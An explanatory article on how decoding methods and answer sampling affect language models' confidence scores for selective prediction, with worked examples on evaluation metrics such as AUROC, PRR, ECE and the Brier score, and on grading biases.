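# How decoding and answer sampling affect a language model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones

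## Answers, decoding and the option to decline

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. A procedure called decoding then uses these probabilities to produce text. The same model can give a right answer under one decoding procedure and a wrong one under another.

A system built on such a model can also decline to answer. To decline when its answer is likely to be wrong, it needs a confidence score, a number that is high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. Decoding affects this score too. Most of the evidence about this effect comes from short factual questions and from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026.

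The example used throughout is a trivia question from the opening of *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023), "Which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting?" OPT-2.7B, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, answered "Vitamin C", but the correct answer is vitamin K. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a model gives "Vitamin C" 0.40, "Vitamin K" 0.30, "K" 0.20, "Vitamin D" 0.05 and one other string 0.05, and that each answer is a single token. "Vitamin K" and "K" mean the same thing here, so the meaning "vitamin K" has probability 0.50, more than any other meaning, although "Vitamin C" is the most probable string.

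### The probability of a whole answer

Real answers usually run over several tokens. At each step the model computes a raw number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax converts these numbers into positive probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, given the question x, is the product

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

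No factor exceeds 1, so the product can only shrink as the answer grows. An answer of two tokens with probability 0.6 each gets 0.36. An answer of ten tokens with probability 0.9 each gets 0.35, and so ranks lower, although the model gave a higher probability to every single token in it. The common repair is length normalisation, which takes the n-th root of the product:

p_norm(y | x) = p(y | x)^(1/n).

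Normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.6 for the first answer just described and 0.9 for the second. Its logarithm is the average log-probability per token. Its reciprocal is perplexity, a score used in many of the experiments, so ranking answers by low perplexity is the same as ranking them by high normalised probability.

Dividing a sequence's log-probability by its length came into wide use in machine translation, where the bias toward short outputs was obvious. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) had a Russian–English system search increasingly widely for its most probable translation. With the widest search, it returned an empty string for 37.3% of the sentences, because the empty string had the highest probability. The system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from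 24.9 to 3.7. Dividing by length raised it to 25.3.

Such success does not make the normalised number a good measure of confidence. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that it has little theoretical justification. In their reading, normalising assumes that a model's uncertainty does not depend on the length of its output, which is sometimes roughly true and sometimes false. Normalising can also overcorrect. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and school mathematics, and found that raw sequence probability gave longer outputs less confidence while perplexity gave them more. Both trends were spurious in translation, where output quality hardly changed with length. The n-th root changes nothing in the vitamin example, because n is 1.

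### From probabilities to text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. On the vitamin question, it returns the same wrong answer, "Vitamin C", every time.

Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable answer, either. Suppose one first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while another has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first token and produces a sequence of probability 0.30, missing one of probability 0.36. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) note in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that checking every possible sequence is infeasible. The usual compromise is beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial answers, extends each by every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the probabilities, and again keeps the best k. With k = 2, it finds the sequence that greedy decoding missed. Beam search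 is still a heuristic, because it can discard the opening of the most probable answer.

Beam search can be applied to the vitamin question by treating each word of an answer as one token. The first token "Vitamin" has probability 0.75 (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.05), and "K" has 0.20. A beam of width 2 keeps these two. At the next step, "Vitamin" extends to "Vitamin C" at 0.40, "Vitamin K" at 0.30 and "Vitamin D" at 0.05, while "K" is already complete at 0.20, so the search ends with "Vitamin C" and "Vitamin K". A beam of width 3 also keeps "K", giving three different strings with a total probability of 0.90.

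Random sampling, also called multinomial or ancestral sampling, draws each token according to its probability. A single draw on the vitamin question gives "Vitamin C" four times in ten and one of the two wordings of the right answer, vitamin K, five times in ten, whereas greedy decoding always gets the question wrong. Several draws will often include repeats, since the chance that two of them are the same string is 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.05² + 0.05², or about 0.30.

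Two settings reshape the probabilities before the draw. Sampling temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, values above 1 flatten it, and as T approaches 0 sampling turns into greedy decoding. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches p, discards the rest and rescales. The older top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. Applied to the example, with rounding:

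| Answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.8 | Top-p, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vitamin C" | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| "Vitamin K" | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| "K" | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| "Vitamin D" | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Other string | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaning "vitamin K", both wordings | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

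At T = 0.5, the wrong answer is more probable than both wordings of the right one combined, as it is at any temperature below about 0.66. Top-p sampling with p = 0.6 has the same effect because it discards "K". Sharpening favours the most probable single string, which helps when that string is right, but here it is wrong.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p to solve a different problem. They asked GPT-2 Large, a model of about 760 million parameters, to continue passages for up to 200 tokens. Beam search produced repetitive text, and unrestricted sampling produced incoherent text. They attributed the incoherence to the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get sampled too often. Their well-known criticism of beam search applies to open-ended writing. They note that repetition is less of a problem when the input closely constrains the output, and an answer of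 one or two words leaves little room for it.

In theory, greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, but hosted models often give different ones. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, so the results differ slightly from one batch to the next. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change the answer.

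Users of commercial models may have no control over decoding. According to LiteLLM, a software library that connects to many providers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only the default temperature and top-p settings. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, though another model in the GPT-5 series did return some. Users can still ask the same question several times at the default settings and compare the answers. Beam search and sequence probabilities require more access, which models with downloadable weights reliably provide.

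### Declining to answer

The idea of letting a system decline to answer is much older than language models. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace it to work by Chow in 1957. Early treatments assigned a penalty to each error and each refusal and looked for the policy with the lowest total penalty. Later researchers objected that these penalties are often impossible to specify, and instead studied the trade-off between how often a system answers and how often the answers it gives are wrong.

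Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought this approach to deep neural networks that classify images. Their selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a rule that either accepts the prediction or replaces it with "don't know", depending on whether a confidence score passes a threshold. They used the classifier's largest softmax output as the score, which is already computed for every prediction. They observed that the score only has to rank wrong predictions below right ones and need not be an accurate probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified about 93.5% of the images correctly. When it declined to classify roughly a fifth of the test images, its error on the rest fell below 1%.

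Chen and colleagues carry the definition over to language models. Write ŷ(x) for the answer that decoding returns to question x, g(x) for the confidence score and τ for the threshold. The selective predictor is then

return ŷ(x) if g(x) ≥ τ; decline if g(x) < τ.

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and raising the threshold τ lowers it. If g(x) is the probability of the returned answer, the vitamin question scores 0.40, so the system declines at a threshold of 0.5 and answers "Vitamin C" at 0.3.

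Several assumptions that hold for the image classifier fail for free text. The classifier computes a number for each of its ten classes, but a language model has unlimited possible answers, and a system examines only the few that its decoding produces.

The classes are also mutually exclusive, whereas many strings can express the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked for the capital of France. In one case it assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London". In another it assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". A score based only on the most probable string is the same in both cases, although the total probability of the meaning "Paris" is 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second. Real models also split probability between similar strings. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with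 decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) had Llama 1 13B continue a passage of *The Great Gatsby* and found three nearly identical continuations with probabilities of 0.148, 0.143 and 0.067.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, show how splitting probability among wordings can put a wrong answer first. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, with "USA" and "Canada" as the options, GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", "Canada" comes out ahead, because most of the right answer's probability goes to its more common names. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition among wordings cannot change the winner in multiple choice if the strings outside the list of options together hold less probability than the gap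 between the top two options. In the vitamin example, the gap between "Vitamin C" and "Vitamin K" is 0.10 and "K" alone holds 0.20, so adding the probabilities of "K" and "Vitamin K" changes the winner.

Grading the answers also takes judgement. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, exceeded 0.7. If the only reference were "Vitamin K", the answer "K" would score 0.67 on the usual form of Rouge-L and count as wrong. The example here counts both wordings as right.

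There is also no ready-made score g(x). The model gives a probability for each token, but it was not trained to make the product of those probabilities track whether the answer is true. Someone has to construct g(x) from the probabilities, from other answers, or from the model's own judgement of its answer.

### Where decoding enters

Decoding first determines which answer the system returns and is graded on. On the vitamin question, greedy decoding returns a wrong answer and a rule that picks the most probable meaning returns a right one, so changing the decoder can change a system's accuracy before any answer is scored. A fair test of two scores therefore applies both to the same returned answer. In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues chose the answer with beam search and then applied each score to it.

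Many scores also compare the returned answer with alternative answers decoded from the same model. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) observe in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* that most existing methods draw these alternatives at random. Ten random draws on the vitamin question would contain, on average, four copies of "Vitamin C" and five answers that contradict it by naming vitamin K. Beam search of width 3 would instead give "Vitamin C", "Vitamin K" and "K" once each, along with their exact probabilities. Both methods provide evidence against "Vitamin C", but only the random draws change from run to run.

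The last place where decoding matters is training, where its effect is less visible. A developer can teach a model self-evaluation, the ability to judge whether a given answer is correct, by showing it answers labeled "correct" or "wrong". Chen and colleagues generate these answers with the model itself. For the vitamin question, beam search would supply "Vitamin C" as a wrong example and "Vitamin K" as a right one, both of which the model is likely to give. Sampling at a very low temperature would mostly repeat "Vitamin C", while sampling at a very high one would include strings that the system would almost never return to a user.

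## How separation and calibration are measured

A confidence score has good separation, also called discrimination, if it ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. A score can have either property without the other, so the two are measured separately.

Suppose a system answers six questions, three of them correctly. Its scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for the right answers and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 for the wrong ones.

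### Separation

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(g_right > g_wrong) + ½ P(g_right = g_wrong).

Three right and three wrong answers make nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in eight of them. In the ninth, the wrong answer scores 0.7 and the right one 0.6. AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

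A user of selective prediction would rather know how accurate the system is when it answers only some of the questions. Lowering the threshold past one score at a time gives the accuracy-coverage curve:

| Lowest score accepted | That answer is | Coverage | Accuracy | Accuracy under a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | right | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | wrong | 50% | 67% | 100% |
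| 0.6 | right | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.4 | wrong | 83% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | wrong | 100% | 50% | 50% |

At two-thirds coverage, the system answers four questions and gets 75% of them right. Declining more questions doesn't always raise accuracy. At half coverage, accuracy drops to 67% because the system declines a question it had answered correctly and still answers one it gets wrong.

AUACC is the area under this curve. Averaging the six accuracies gives 0.75, compared with 0.81 for a perfect ranking. A random score would average 0.50, which is the system's accuracy when it answers everything, so an AUACC is hard to interpret without knowing that accuracy.

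The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, builds the two reference points into the measure:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection).

Here PRR is (0.753 − 0.500) / (0.808 − 0.500) = 0.82. It is 0 for random rejection, 1 for perfect rejection, and negative for a score that tends to reject right answers first. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software library and benchmark for such scores, credits the measure to Malinin and colleagues (2017), and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses the same formula. PRR also works with partial credit, such as a translation's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas AUROC needs every answer marked right or wrong.

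PRR values from different papers may not be comparable. Fadeeva and colleagues compute the areas only up to a maximum rejection rate, and a different limit would give different values. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) gives the formula as the score's area divided by a perfect score's area, without subtracting a random baseline. On the six answers that ratio would be 0.93, and even a random score would get 0.62. The paper's results include negative values, which a ratio of two positive areas cannot produce, so its calculations probably did subtract the baseline.

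### Calibration

Expected calibration error, ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Six answers are too few for ten bins, so we use two bins of three. The upper bin has an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.67, the lower bin has 0.40 and 0.33, and the ECE is 0.10. With three bins of two answers, the ECE would be 0.20. ECE therefore depends on the choice of bins, though much less with thousands of answers.

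The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) / 6 = 0.15.

A lower Brier score is better. The wrong answer given 0.7 confidence contributes more than half of the total. The score improves with better calibration and with better separation, so a change in it could come from either or both.

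Squaring every score shows how independent the two properties are. The scores become 0.81, 0.64, 0.49, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, and their order stays the same. In the last column of the table, every answer has a score of 0.5.

| Measure | Original scores | Squared scores | 0.5 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| AUACC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| PRR | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Average confidence | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
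| ECE | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Squaring the scores leaves all three measures of separation unchanged, since they depend only on the order. Half of the answers are right, and squaring moves the average score from above 0.5 to below it, so the system goes from overconfident to underconfident on average. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the system answers four questions using the original scores and two using the squared ones. The constant score puts all six answers in one bin and is perfectly calibrated on them, but it is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

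### Two uses of temperature

Temperature can rescale a confidence the system has already computed, or change the probabilities from which it draws its answers. Only rescaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of answers by confidence, and only under a certain condition.

For a judgement between two options, such as True and False, rescaling turns a confidence g into

g′ = g^(1/T) / (g^(1/T) + (1 − g)^(1/T)).

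With T = 2.5, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.86, 0.9 becomes 0.71, and 0.6 becomes 0.54. Every value moves toward 0.5, but their order never changes.

Kadavath and colleagues tried this remedy on a model trained with human feedback, a process that rewards responses people prefer. Their ordinary language models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, which did not surprise them, because such training tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward. Setting T to 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on three different evaluations. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no single temperature can undo. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism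 Modulate Change* (2025) reports a similar correction for Gemma 3 12B, with a best temperature of 3.3 on questions with two options.

The same formula applies to P(True). In the format that Kadavath and colleagues use, the model sees a question and a proposed answer, then chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A) True". If the two probabilities add up to 1, rescaling them cannot change which of two proposed answers has the higher P(True). Rescaling can therefore improve calibration, but it cannot help the system choose which answers to withhold.

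With more than two options, temperature scaling can change AUROC, because the rescaled confidence in one option also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) nevertheless describes AUROC as invariant to temperature scaling in an experiment with four options per question.

The same thing happens when temperature changes the draws. Suppose each answer's score is the share of random draws that match it exactly. In the vitamin question, "Vitamin C" has probability 0.40. In a second question, the returned answer has probability 0.45, and two alternatives have probabilities 0.45 and 0.10. At T = 1, the second answer has the higher expected score, 0.45 against 0.40. At T = 0.5, "Vitamin C" has the higher expected score, 0.54 against 0.49. Lowering the temperature raises the score of "Vitamin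 C" more because none of its alternatives is as probable as the second answer's main alternative. If the second answer is right and "Vitamin C" is wrong, the lower temperature ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

The effect can be large, and it can go the other way. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, drew ten answers per question from Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They scored each question by semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over distinct meanings, and graded the greedy answer at every temperature. AUROC was 0.755 at T = 1, 0.833 at T = 0.5 and 0.849 at a temperature fitted on separate questions. Fitting a temperature is a standard way to improve calibration, but here it also improved separation because it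 changed the sampled answers.

### Keeping the returned answer fixed

A new decoding method often changes the returned answer as well as its score. Suppose that in the six-answer example a new decoder turns the wrong answer at 0.2 into a right one and leaves the scores unchanged. Accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, and AUACC from 0.75 to 0.78. But the score now separates right answers from wrong ones less well, because its lowest value belongs to a right answer. AUROC falls from 0.89 to 0.63, and PRR from 0.82 to 0.47. Anyone looking only at AUACC would wrongly conclude that the confidence score had improved.

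In a more extreme case, Chen and colleagues tuned OPT-2.7B on SQuAD, a set of questions about given passages, which raised its accuracy from 36.0% to 83.3%. Scoring its answers with P(True) gave an AUROC of 49.4% before tuning and 49.5% after, no better than guessing either time, but the AUACC rose from 34.8% to 82.6%. AUACC can even be higher where the score is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 56.9% with the untuned OPT-2.7B and 45.6% with OPT-30B, yet the larger model had the higher AUACC, 36.2% against 24.9%, because it answered more questions correctly.

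AUROC and PRR account for overall accuracy, but they also depend on which answers are wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues compared up to nine decoding procedures per model, using each one to produce both the returned answer and its score. With Zephyr 7B on TriviaQA, PRR based on the answer's probability was 64.9 for greedy decoding and 53.3 for beam search, where 100 is perfect. This comparison is useful for choosing a complete system, but it doesn't show whether beam search gave worse scores to the same answers or returned answers whose errors were harder to detect.

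Earlier work scored the spread of random draws but graded a separate greedy answer. Lamb and colleagues instead took the final answer from the meaning with the most confidence among the draws. With Qwen on SQuAD at the fitted temperature, the AUROC of semantic entropy based on simple counts rose from 0.707 to 0.780. Part of that gain may come from grading, because they compared up to four wordings from the chosen meaning with the reference and counted the answer as right if any one matched, while a greedy answer gets only one chance.

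Holding the returned answer fixed avoids these problems. Fadeeva and colleagues do this in their main experiment by grading the greedy answer and changing only how they find the ten alternatives. In a separate test, they return the top beam-search answer instead. If a decoder also finds better answers, that benefit is best reported as accuracy at full coverage.

### Ties among ten draws

Even with the returned answer fixed, decoding affects how finely a score can distinguish questions. The share of ten draws that agree with an answer can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the returned answer has probability 0.99 on one question and 0.95 on another, all ten draws will match it about 90% of the time on the first and about 60% of the time on the second. The two questions therefore tie at a perfect score more than half the time.

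Ties can raise or lower AUROC. In the six-answer example, a tie between the right answer at 0.8 and the wrong one at 0.7 would lower it to 0.83, while a tie between the wrong answer at 0.7 and the right one at 0.6 would raise it to 0.94. Ties also affect the accuracy-coverage curve. If 300 out of 1,000 questions have a perfect score, no threshold can select only 100 of them, so the accuracy at 10% coverage depends on how the software happens to order the tied questions. Breaking ties at random or averaging over the possible orders makes the comparison fair.

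More draws give a finer scale but may not improve separation much. Lamb and colleagues varied the number of draws from 5 to 25 with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. AUROC stayed largely stable, while calibration improved up to roughly ten draws and then levelled off.

### How grading can favour a score

All these measures except average confidence require each answer to be marked right or wrong, and researchers usually use an automatic grader for this. Rouge-L, the measure of word overlap that Chen and colleagues use, can go wrong even on the vitamin question. Suppose the reference answer is "Vitamin K" and a system replies "The vitamin that helps regulate blood clotting is vitamin K." Both reference words appear in order, so recall is 1, but they make up only two of the reply's ten words, so precision is 0.2. The usual form of Rouge-L, F1, combines the two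 into a score of 0.33. The wrong answer "Vitamin C" has a precision and recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.50. With a pass mark of 0.4, the grader would reject the right answer and accept the wrong one.

Random grading errors do limited harm. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive that if a grader reverses each verdict with probability p, regardless of the answer, the measured value becomes

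AUROC_noisy = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

If half of the answers are right and p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.89 would be measured as about 0.81 and one of 0.80 as 0.74, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same.

Grading errors related to the confidence score are worse, because they can change which score ranks best. For example, raw sequence probability gives long answers low confidence, and Rouge-L F1 penalises them too. When a long answer is right, it gets low confidence and the grader marks it wrong, so raw sequence probability is credited with detecting an error that doesn't exist.

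Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, applied eight kinds of confidence score to greedy answers from four models of about 7 billion parameters on four question sets, and graded the answers in seven ways. They asked the models to reply in one brief but complete sentence, so the answers could differ in length. The ranking of the confidence scores changed with the grader. Two baselines that used only the answer's length did well under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when another language model judged the answers.

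To find out which graders to trust, Santilli and colleagues collected four human verdicts on each of 450 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The language-model judges agreed best with the human verdicts. They included AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, whose grades also showed no dependence on length. Rouge-L recall came next. It ignores the length of the reply, but it would accept "Vitamin C or vitamin K" because the reply contains both words of the reference answer. The grading instructions in *Why Don't You Know?* prevent this by counting a reply with several conflicting candidates as incorrect.

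The distortion can be large. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that perplexity, tested on Mistral 7B's answers to search queries, had an AUROC of 0.852 under Rouge-L and 0.584 under a language-model judge. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, so it scored slightly below perplexity under Rouge-L but well above it under the judge. With Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity's AUROC barely changed, from 0.709 to 0.700. In another test on Mistral's answers, duplicating their sentences four times raised the measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 without adding any information.

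Length can also be a genuine sign of error. *The Illusion of Progress* found that Mistral's wrong answers tended to be longer when a language model judged the answers and the prompt included five examples. On TriviaQA, length alone reached an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.637 for perplexity and 0.765 for semantic entropy. For Llama on the same questions, length reached only 0.640 and semantic entropy 0.849. A score that tracks length isn't necessarily bad, but testing it requires a grader that isn't itself influenced by length.

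Language-model judges make mistakes, and their verdicts can vary with the prompt or between runs. If the same model both scores and judges the answers, its mistakes in the two roles may coincide. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately under several judges and averaging the results; using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation of the estimate. They also measured how much choosing a favourable grader could improve a score's ranking. Perplexity was among the three best scores in 12.5% of cases under their averaged judges, but in 44.4% with the most favourable grader for each case.

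This matters for experiments on decoding because a new decoder can change the length of the returned answers, which can change their grades. Fadeeva and colleagues avoid most of the problem by keeping the greedy answer and grading it with AlignScore. Chen and colleagues also keep the answer fixed, but grade it with Rouge-L. Their tuned models have learned from the reference answers and probably give similarly short ones, which should reduce the length bias. Their results for untuned models are more susceptible to it.

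## The probability of the returned answer as a confidence score

The confidence score that takes the least compute is the probability of the returned answer, because it doesn't require generating alternative answers. Researchers usually record it as a negative log-probability, where a higher number means less confidence. The answer "Vitamin C", with a probability of 0.40, has a negative log-probability of −ln 0.40 = 0.92.

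A second cheap score is the average entropy of the answer's tokens. At each step t, entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

H_t = − Σ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × log₂ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over every token v.

For the vitamin question, the entropy is 1.95 bits. Unlike the probability of the answer, entropy depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. If the chosen token has probability 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit when a single other token has the remaining 0.5, but 3.82 bits when fifty tokens share it equally.

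Hosted models that reveal token probabilities usually give them only for the few most probable tokens at each step, but these may be enough to estimate entropy. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) examined 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral Small 3.1 24B and found that the median combined probability of all tokens outside the top ten was below 0.0001. They also trained a detector that uses the highest entropy values in an answer as well as the average, because a single uncertain token can signal an error in an otherwise confident sentence.

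A high-probability answer to one trivia question can be more likely to be right than a low-probability answer to another, even though the most probable story for a prompt can be dull. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) had people rate stories and summaries produced by several decoders. The worst-rated stories tended to have high probability under the model, and the best had a probability close to the average for text sampled from it. These ratings don't rule out using probability as a confidence score, because they compare different texts written for the same prompt, while a confidence score compares answers to different questions.

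### The argument from scoring rules

Until recently, researchers used sequence probability mainly as a baseline, with little theory behind it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) derives it from proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasting the true distribution minimizes the expected loss. If the outcomes are answers drawn from the model itself, the model's expected loss measures the uncertainty in its own distribution.

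The choice of rule determines the measure. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss for an outcome y is −log p(y | x), and the expected loss is the entropy of the distribution over whole answers. Semantic entropy applies the same rule to meanings. Under the zero-one rule, the loss is 0 if the outcome is the model's most probable answer y* and 1 otherwise, so the expected loss is

1 − p(y* | x).

For the vitamin question, this probability is 0.60. Ranking questions from highest to lowest probability gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest −log p(y* | x), the negative log-probability of the most probable answer.

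In practice, the maximum probability is easier to estimate than an average over all possible answers. Six random draws on the vitamin question have a 95% chance of including "Vitamin C", and greedy decoding finds it at once. An entropy estimate also depends on improbable answers, which a small sample often misses. Aichberger and colleagues simulated 2,000 distributions over four-token sequences with a vocabulary of 20 tokens. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum, while entropy estimates varied considerably even with several samples. They therefore use the probability of the greedy answer to approximate the maximum, although greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence.

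The derivation shows that the score is legitimate, but not that it is better than entropy, since both come from proper scoring rules. Under the zero-one rule, uncertainty depends only on the probability of the top answer, so it is the same for an answer at 0.40 with one rival at 0.39 as for an answer at 0.40 with sixty rivals at 0.01 each.

The full derivation contains a second term, for uncertainty about whether the model's parameters are the right ones. Aichberger and colleagues, like most earlier researchers, leave it out because it is too hard to estimate. The remaining term measures how concentrated the model's answers are. If a model has learned a falsehood from consistent training data, its answers can be highly concentrated on that falsehood.

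### One greedy answer against ten random draws

Aichberger and colleagues tested the score on six models: Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba at 7 billion, each with and without instruction tuning. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of elementary mathematics problems. The models answered in either a short phrase or a full sentence. The researchers applied every score to the same greedy answer, and the competing scores used ten randomly sampled answers at a temperature tuned on separate questions.

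The probability of the greedy answer had an average AUROC of 0.721. The best alternative, a form of semantic entropy that counts how many sampled answers share each meaning, reached 0.707. When each system answered only the 80% of questions on which it was most confident, average accuracy was 72.9% using the greedy answer's probability and 72.0% using the best score based on sampled answers. The gains are small, but the greedy answer's probability requires roughly a tenth of the compute for generation.

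Sequence probability came first in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer type and grader. It lost in two combinations for Falcon Mamba's full-sentence answers and in all three for the instruction-tuned Llama 70B, though two of the Llama losses were by 0.01 or less. The Llama model is the closest of the six to a modern commercial assistant, so the overall average may overstate how well sequence probability works for such systems.

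Full sentences were much harder in general. The table averages the AUROC over the six models:

| Returned answer and score | Short phrases, graded by word overlap | Short phrases, graded by a language model | Sentences, graded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer, raw probability | 0.826 | 0.720 | 0.617 |
| Greedy answer, normalised probability | 0.815 | 0.713 | 0.547 |
| Beam search answer (5 beams), raw probability | 0.832 | 0.723 | 0.572 |

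Length normalisation lowered AUROC for every model and answer type, most of all for sentences. Aichberger and colleagues explain that averaging dilutes the few improbable tokens that carry the information. For example, if the token carrying the key fact in a ten-token sentence has probability 0.4 and the other nine have 0.99 each, the sentence's raw probability is 0.37 but its normalised probability is 0.904. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 has a raw probability of 0.81 and a normalised one of 0.900. Normalisation therefore ranks the doubtful sentence slightly above the more certain short answer. Raw probability is also biased, against long outputs, but on these questions that was the smaller problem.

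Beam search finds more probable answers than greedy decoding, so in theory the answer's probability should be a better confidence score. Its AUROC rose slightly on short phrases but fell from 0.617 to 0.572 on sentences. Some of that decline probably occurred because beam search also returned different answers whose errors were harder to detect. The version of semantic entropy that only counts draws doesn't use the returned answer's probability, yet its AUROC on sentences also fell, from about 0.61 to 0.58.

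In a further test on TriviaQA, Aichberger and colleagues scored a single answer by its own probability and varied only how they decoded it. The score separated right answers from wrong ones clearly better with greedy decoding than with random sampling, and beam search added little. This supports using the most probable answer rather than a randomly sampled one.

### Probability split between wordings

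The score still treats each string separately. If the system in the vitamin example returned "Vitamin K", its confidence would be 0.30, although the model gives that meaning a probability of 0.50. With a threshold of 0.45, the system would withhold this right answer, which it would have given if the probabilities of "K" and "Vitamin K" were added together. The wrong answer, "Vitamin C", would also rank above "Vitamin K".

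This can change the ranking of answers by confidence when some answers lose a larger proportion of their probability than others. A year has few common wordings, while a person can go by a surname, a full name or a title. Questions about people may therefore get lower confidence than questions about dates, even when the model assigns the same total probability to each answer's meaning.

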